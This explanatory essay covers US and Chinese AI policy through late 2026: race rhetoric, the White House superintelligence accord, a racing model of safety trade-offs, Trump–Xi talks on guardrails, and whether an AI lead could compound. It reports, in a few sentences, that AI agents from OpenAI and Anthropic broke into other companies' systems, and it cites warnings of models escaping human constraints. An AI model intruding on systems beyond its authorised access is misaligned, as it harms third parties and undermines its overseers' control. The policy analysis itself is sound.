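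Much of the plan is about spreading the use of AI. It states that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", which is closer to the 2021 commission's analogy with roads than to a Moon landing. But foreigners paid attention to the plan's language of dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

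### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order to use AI for scientific research. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) describes "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Other members of the administration also compared the effort's scale with that of the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

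The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, runs the mission. The department is to build a shared platform from the government's supercomputers and its very large collection of scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that propose hypotheses and test them, in some cases by directing robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems to tackle, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

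The Genesis Mission has little in common with the Manhattan Project, which was a mostly secret effort to make one weapon. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science, but there is no agreed way to measure either. The order that launched the mission also provided no money. Several of its main tasks, and the order as a whole, depend on what Congress chooses to fund, whereas the leaders of the Manhattan Project got almost anything they asked for. Genesis is more a research programme than a race, but it could still be very useful, perhaps more so than a crash programme for AGI.

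### "Not going to be putting on brakes"

In 2026 the administration began asking companies for safety measures, while insisting it would not slow them down. In June Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

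On 26 September, after his summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading," he said of China.

Three days later he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

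The accord is one page long. The companies promised internal controls, an internal safety team, outside audits and a board committee to check that they fix problems. They also said they would work to keep their systems from hacking or getting into other systems "in unintended ways". Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it morally binding, but it creates no requirement the government can enforce. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* points out that the government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself.

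In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. On 3 December its members met six companies to set dates for the AI accord. The companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

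None of these measures requires a company to delay a model. They fit a government that now accepts some of the warnings about AI but still thinks slowing down is the greater risk.

### Compared with Apollo

Kuiken told Axios that Apollo and the Manhattan Project were "all contracts with industry", so a government AGI programme would work the same way. Companies did build most of the hardware for Apollo, but to NASA's specifications and with NASA's money. American AI companies work very differently.

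| | Apollo | American AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mostly companies and their investors |
| Who owns the results | The government | The companies |
| Who sets the goal | The president, with Congress's support | Each company for itself |
| When it is finished | When a crew has landed on the Moon and returned | No agreed point |
| Share of the American economy | About 0.75% at the 1966 peak (all of NASA) | About 0.9% in 2025 (private investment only) |

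AI investment has almost certainly overtaken Apollo as a share of the American economy. In 1966 NASA took about 4.4% of federal spending, which was then about 17% of the economy, so NASA's share of the economy was about 0.75%. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion, or about 0.9% of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. That figure is probably too low, because it counts the money investors put into AI companies but not what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres. Amazon and Microsoft each invested more than $75 billion in 2024, together at least another 0.5% of the economy. Not all of that was for AI, and including it would count some money twice, because AI start-ups spend part of their investors' money on renting those data centres.

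The government spends little by comparison. Even the 2021 commission, which wanted to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year, aimed for only $32 billion a year by 2026. That would be about 0.1% of the economy, or roughly a seventh of NASA's peak share.

Ownership depends on who funds the work. Under the 1958 Space Act, the government owned inventions that contractors made while working for NASA, unless the agency gave up its claim. AI companies own their models, and the government buys access like any other customer, except that it asks for a month of early access. Even the Genesis order left ownership unsettled. It required the energy secretary to write policies on who will own and license the results, including inventions from experiments directed by AI.

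The government therefore has much less control over the pace than it had over Apollo. Kennedy could set the Moon as the goal, and he or Congress could have cancelled the programme. Trump can remove obstacles for the companies, but to stop them he would need legal powers or their consent, and the accord relies on consent. The companies could also slow down for reasons unrelated to China. Apollo never had to earn a profit, but investors in AI expect one and may stop funding the companies if it does not come.

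### How companies used the race

Companies that own the technology benefit or lose depending on how the government describes it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have studied how the industry used the race with China to win contracts and influence policy. Transformer has published a summary by one of them. Their examples extend well beyond those from 2017 and 2018.

Some executives who urged the United States to win the AI race led companies that sold to the armed forces. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, argued that either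 "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Others wanted less regulation. In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its head said a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. When the White House asked for comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI and loosen copyright rules on training data.

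The campaign has since moved into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes WIRED reporting that a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers in the spring of 2026 to make videos that cast China as a technological threat.

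These examples are good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but weaker evidence that officials got it from them, because officials could read China's own published plan to lead the world in AI. The companies also disagreed about what the race required. Anthropic cited China in calling for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology.

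Critics of the race also have backers with interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy and has close links with Anthropic.

### The security case

An argument can be correct even if the people making it profit from it. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race have legitimate concerns, and each of their claims has to be judged on its own evidence. Nobody has produced evidence of the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described in 2017. The warning about SB 1047 is harder to judge. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and DeepSeek nearly caught up within four months anyway. Light regulation had not kept China far behind, but nobody can say what the law would have changed.

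The military argument is stronger. The 2021 commission pointed out that human operators cannot keep up with cyberattacks or drone swarms that work at machine speed, so a country without AI of its own would have trouble defending itself. This is a reason to have good AI even if no lead is ever decisive. The war in Ukraine has given this argument some support.

Politicians of both parties accept some version of this policy. The Republican John Moolenaar says that AI is "already changing how we fight wars", and that the country needs a "decisive lead" because it must not let Beijing dominate the technology (Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*). The Democrat Chuck Schumer has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Asked whether people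 might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

His answer covers which government should have AGI, but not whether either government could control it. The case for strong defences also leaves open how much safety a country should give up to get them. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to medicines, cars and power stations.

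Some supporters of competition with China oppose extending it to superintelligence. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States should "dominate" by building AI, spreading it and cutting regulation, and should get AI to its soldiers in days instead of months or years. But he said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States might need a treaty with China.

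## The 2026 Trump–Xi talks and the risks of racing

A country can win a race to build powerful AI and still be worse off if it won by skipping the precautions that would have kept the AI under control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes when competitors are likely to take that risk. The three wrote it at Oxford University several years before either the American or the Chinese government had an AI strategy.

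### The racing model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, for building AI and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

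The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much each team minds another team winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower can accept defeat or try to overtake. Accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. To overtake, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as

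*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
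| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, a leader that aimed for a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the follower would get about 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) by accepting defeat.

In the formula, doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity, so it supports two policies that tend to have different backers. One is to increase the lead, which gives the leader more room for precautions. This is probably the best safety argument for export controls. The other is to reduce enmity, because a rival that can accept losing has less reason to take risks.

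The two policies can also work against each other. Suppose chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level would then fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in this derivation, because the leader is trying to avoid being overtaken. An American government that believes it is ahead should therefore care a good deal about how much Beijing would mind an American victory, and speeches about global dominance presumably make Beijing mind more.

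Their most surprising result is that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows everybody's. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Risk falls when skill counts for more than cutting corners. If the two teams' capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, the chance of disaster when everybody knows everybody's capability drops from 67% to about 42%.

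By this logic, the public tests that put Chinese models a few months behind American ones could be adding to the danger, because both sides can see from them that the race is close. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need for an agreement.

The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be estimates of the real risk. It assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, which, of the three conditions for a race, is the hardest to establish for AI. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a team a few months behind could release an unsafe AI of its own. Safety always slows teams down in the model, but it may also attract customers who prefer a system they can trust. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could include uncertain capabilities, different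 levels of enmity and a race that develops over time.

The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker, but the American side consists of several companies that compete with one another at least as hard as they compete with China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little to limit that rivalry unless it also bound the companies.

### Race talk as a risk

Enmity depends partly on what each side thinks the other is trying to do, so the way leaders talk can change it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the language of a race as a risk in itself, on top of the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued that China was not racing to superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues thank him for discussing their model, so his argument and theirs are not entirely independent.

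Talk of an AI race could bring one about. If American officials keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials have more reason to prevent an American win, and whatever they do next will look like proof that they were racing all along. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), which starts from Putin's remark about ruling the world, similarly argues that the "arms race" story rests on a mistaken view of the risks from AI and creates new risks.

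In May 2026, Trump gave an example of how believing in a race can discourage efforts to make it safer. When Fox News asked whether the United States and China might agree on guardrails for AI, he said that he and Xi had discussed it and that he wanted some. But he thought guardrails were "a little hard" to propose "when we are competing with each other", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

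Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept, though, that race talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its plan to lead in AI. Gentler language would not have reduced the number of chips in either country's data centres. Wording probably matters most where the facts are unclear, as with a rival's intentions, and much less where governments can see for themselves what the other side is doing.

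### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to chip controls. They issued no joint statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

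That November, President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits of 2026, calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments used the phrase, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented the summit as a set of business deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

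On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement, Geopolitechs noted, although the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". Bessent described a fairly narrow aim of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Even this will be difficult, because the leading Chinese companies release open-weight models.

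The talks had begun by the time Xi came to Washington in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials had just held a first session while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". But at the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

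The two governments' written accounts of the September summit match closely. According to The Korea Times, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same points. China's foreign ministry added that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, CBS News reported.

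Trump refused to go further. He ruled out slowing American development and said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the leader in a competition does not "open it up".

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting American chips abroad, which Bessent's department had helped write.

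Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese government also reported that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Putin joined the two leaders for their first three-way meeting, which produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

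Bessent is the only source for the best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

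The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry, May and September |
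| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry, September |
| Keeping AI under human control in general | Speech by Bessent, November | Official account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Television interview with Bessent | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference | Only a general promise of more cooperation |

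Beijing may not accept everything American officials say it agreed to. In September the White House announced that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the military understanding is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm every strike. An army could satisfy a loose version of the rule while letting drones choose thousands of targets.

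Both countries also want AI to make their forces faster, which makes any such rule harder to uphold. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army hopes to gain an advantage by acting faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on whatever the machine recommends. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, less than two months before the Shenzhen meeting.

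The incident channel is a smaller promise but may be more useful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have broken into other companies' systems. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Armstrong and colleagues' model omits this danger because its teams can harm each other only by building a faulty AI.

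But a channel works only if the government responsible knows what happened and admits it, and if the other government answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The argument over slowing down

Some of the strongest calls to slow down have come from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

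In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in developing advanced models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, while Trump dismissed the claim that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported these reactions in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

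Amodei opposes a general pause, but in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require the leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government would have the power to block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This would limit how fast AI could improve itself and give people time to find out whether the new model was safe.

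The waiting period would use up part of the American lead. A six-month lead, which is in the middle of most of the 2026 estimates, would be gone after two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits if Chinese companies kept up their current pace. They might slow down too, because they partly follow what American companies have already tried and would have less to follow if those companies slowed down. Anthropic also supports strict chip controls, which fits this plan because a longer lead would allow more waiting.

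David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small ones, so the charge is more convincing against those requirements than against the government power to block training or the wait after each big advance. Those two measures would restrict the leading companies first, including Anthropic.

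Trump argues against slowing AI development because the United States is ahead and should stay there. The racing model partly supports this, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer. But the lead reduces risk only if the leader gives up some of it to take precautions. The leader in the model always does this, because it gains nothing from being less safe than it needs to be to stay ahead. A real government can choose to keep its whole lead instead.

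Bessent gave CNBC a different reason to keep going. He said that any attack using AI "comes from" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The claim about Chinese models is overstated, given what American companies have disclosed about their own agents. The claim about defence is more reasonable, because a better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker with a worse model exploits them. This supports giving defenders early access to the best models, but it does not determine how soon a company should build the next one.

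Trump's position softened somewhat after Shenzhen. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to what Putin said in 2017. At the summit, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while China wants the United Nations to play the central role in AI rules, so any guardrails the two countries agree on will probably be bilateral.

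Chinese warnings about AI have become more severe. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the website LessWrong.

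A sceptic can reply that China is behind and so has an interest in persuading the United States to slow down, which is how Trump sees its motives. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for Communist Party officials, so it would be an odd place for a message meant to mislead Americans. The essay suggests that some people in the party take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that the government would accept limits on its own companies.

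The essay also complicates the argument that China is not racing. Chinese officials who expect AI to remain an ordinary industrial technology have no reason to fear an intelligence explosion or to want to start one first. Those who think one is possible may want an agreement to prevent it, but may also want a Chinese programme in case the agreement fails.

### Checking an agreement

Neither government is likely to hold back for long unless it can tell whether the other is holding back too. Some evidence would be easy to collect, since satellites can spot large data centres and governments can trace most chip sales, though not smuggled ones.

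However, satellites cannot show what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an operator can switch between the two without any change visible from above. Better training methods also get more out of the same chips, as DeepSeek showed, so a limit on computing power that is safe when it is set might be too high a year later.

Inspectors inside the data centres would learn much more. They could compare an operator's records with the electricity it had used, or rerun a sample of the recorded work to see whether the results matched. But an inspector or a spy could also copy a model's weights, which are only numbers, whereas they could not carry a missile out of a missile base. The Soviet Union similarly feared exposure when Kennedy offered a joint Moon mission in 1963. The Outer Space Treaty avoided most of this problem because a base on the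 Moon is hard to hide.

Inspections would also show each side exactly how far ahead or behind it was, and in the racing model, that knowledge increases risk. But that result depends on each team choosing its safety level alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trust each other enough could agree on more safety than any would choose separately, and inspections would help them keep such an agreement.

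Verification needs only to reveal cheating before the cheater gains a lead that the other side cannot make up. If a secret project needed six months to produce a clearly better model and inspectors discovered it after two, the other side would have four months to respond. But if AI could improve itself in a few weeks, two months would be too late. People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion therefore have the least reason to rely on inspections to enforce an agreement, although they have the most reason to want one.

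The understanding on military decisions would be even harder to check. Bondar inferred from the lack of a modem in later wreckage that Russia's V2U drones were choosing their own targets. A drone with a modem may or may not wait for a person's approval before it strikes, and its owner can change that with a software update.

The dialogue and the incident channel avoid most of these difficulties, since neither country gives up much by taking part, even if the other is not sincere. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could have a more lasting effect. Any treaty limiting dangerous models would have to define them, and the two governments do not yet share a way to measure what a model can do.

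## Whether leadership in AI would bring control of the world

When Trump said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", he did not explain how a lead in AI would give one country power over the rest. People who have tried to explain it usually make an argument with four steps:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems.
2. Progress speeds up, and a small lead becomes a large one.
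3. The leader uses its better AI to gain superiority in weapons, cyberattack and economic output.
4. Rivals can no longer catch up, or the leader stops them from trying.

A country would have to complete all four steps to control the world. One that completed only the first three would be rich and well armed, as the United States already is, but would still have to bargain with China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 online series *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, smarter than the best human ones, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology.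 The armies were roughly similar in size, but 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious at first. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote in January 2025 that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have very powerful AI, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but because such AI could help make even smarter AI, the temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In a 2026 essay, he went further, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

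Amodei wants democracies to hold this lead because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI might replace those people. He proposes a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and forbid AI-powered repression. Any country that met its standards could join, and ideally the whole world eventually would. A coalition that decided who could have the most important technology, and on what terms, would have a good deal of power over everyone outside it, though Amodei does not call this control.

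Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12- to 24-month American lead. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, so even Anthropic, which wants the United States well ahead, does not expect a final victory. The company would benefit commercially from the measures it recommends against Chinese companies.

### When a lead widens

Whether a small lead grows depends on how AI improves. If both sides double the capability of their AI every six months and one is a year behind, the leader stays two doublings ahead, so its AI remains four times as capable.

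The result changes if better AI speeds up the next improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews models that use the equation

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*ʳ

where *A* is capability, *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises, and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the example below, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.15. Both sides start from a capability of 1 and follow the same path, but the follower starts 12 months later.

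| Months since the leader started | Steady doubling: leader | Follower | Ratio | Accelerating: leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 36 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 415 | 29 | 14 |
| 48 | 256 | 64 | 4 | 39,700 | 415 | 96 |

The follower is still only 12 months behind in the last row, but those 12 months now separate two very different machines.

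Taken literally, the accelerating path reaches infinity in month 60. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, because some limit would stop it first. If the limit is 1,000 times the starting level, the leader reaches it in month 39, when its AI is about 20 times as capable as the follower's, and the follower catches up in month 51. Even explosive growth may therefore give the leader only a temporary lead, which it would have to use to stop the follower if it wanted to stay ahead.

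It is also uncertain whether *r* is above 1. In one family of models, in which AI does all the research and compute stays constant, *r* = 1 + λ − β. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.65 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.15, as in the table. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.85, and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks over time.

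Ord accounts for the time each round of improvement takes, for instance to train the next AI system. Earlier mathematical models left this out. Capability cannot shoot up towards infinity unless that time shrinks almost to nothing, so he concludes that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. But he also finds equations that produce growth faster than steady doubling without ever reaching infinity, and he expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

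### AI's part in AI research

AI already does a large share of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It estimated in a September post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The second figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the increase is hard to doubt.

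If AI did 26% of the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Under the same assumption, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work, including the parts that people find hardest to hand over. The speed-up could be larger if AI also had better ideas than people do.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. That is nominally equivalent to a million researchers working at human speed. They consider a case in which the copies make progress only ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade of AI development into one year. If the gain were that small, the most likely reason would be a shortage of compute for experiments.

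A shortage of compute would slow everybody, but it would slow China more. Anthropic argues that a country with more chips can run more experiments and find methods that get more out of each chip. The law professors Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns instead. They think electricity and industrial capacity will eventually matter most, and that China may have the advantage in both. Anthropic's argument fits the next few years better, because China is short of chips now and has plenty of power stations.

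### How quickly rivals copy

DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1, although OpenAI had kept its method secret. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's success was enough to help rivals, because it showed them which line of research would work. They also note that Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

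Rivals can also learn from a model by asking it questions. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic thinks that closing this loophole, along with those that let rivals use smuggled and rented chips, could extend a lead of several months to one or two years. That may be optimistic, because better policing of accounts and chips would not stop researchers from changing jobs or reading one another's papers.

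Some technologies are much harder to copy than others. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography for decades, because these depend on expensive factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper.

A more serious objection is that DeepSeek was following a product on public sale. A company that used its best model mainly for AI research could keep it private, so that rivals could not query it or even be sure it existed. They would then have to steal it. Aschenbrenner thinks China could easily do so, because security at American laboratories was poor when he wrote. China would then start its own intelligence explosion from the leader's position. His argument for a lasting lead therefore depends on more secrecy than, by his own account, the leading companies had.

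### From better models to superior power

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison offers a way to estimate how large a lead would have to be to bring control. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast as usual, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two or three years. A lead of six months, roughly what most tests showed in 2026, would equal five years of ordinary progress. That would be useful, but the United States has often been five years ahead of a rival in some weapon without being able to dictate to it. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years of progress, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual. In Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen, the gap is more than 400 years, and opening it in three years would require progress well over 100 times as fast as usual.

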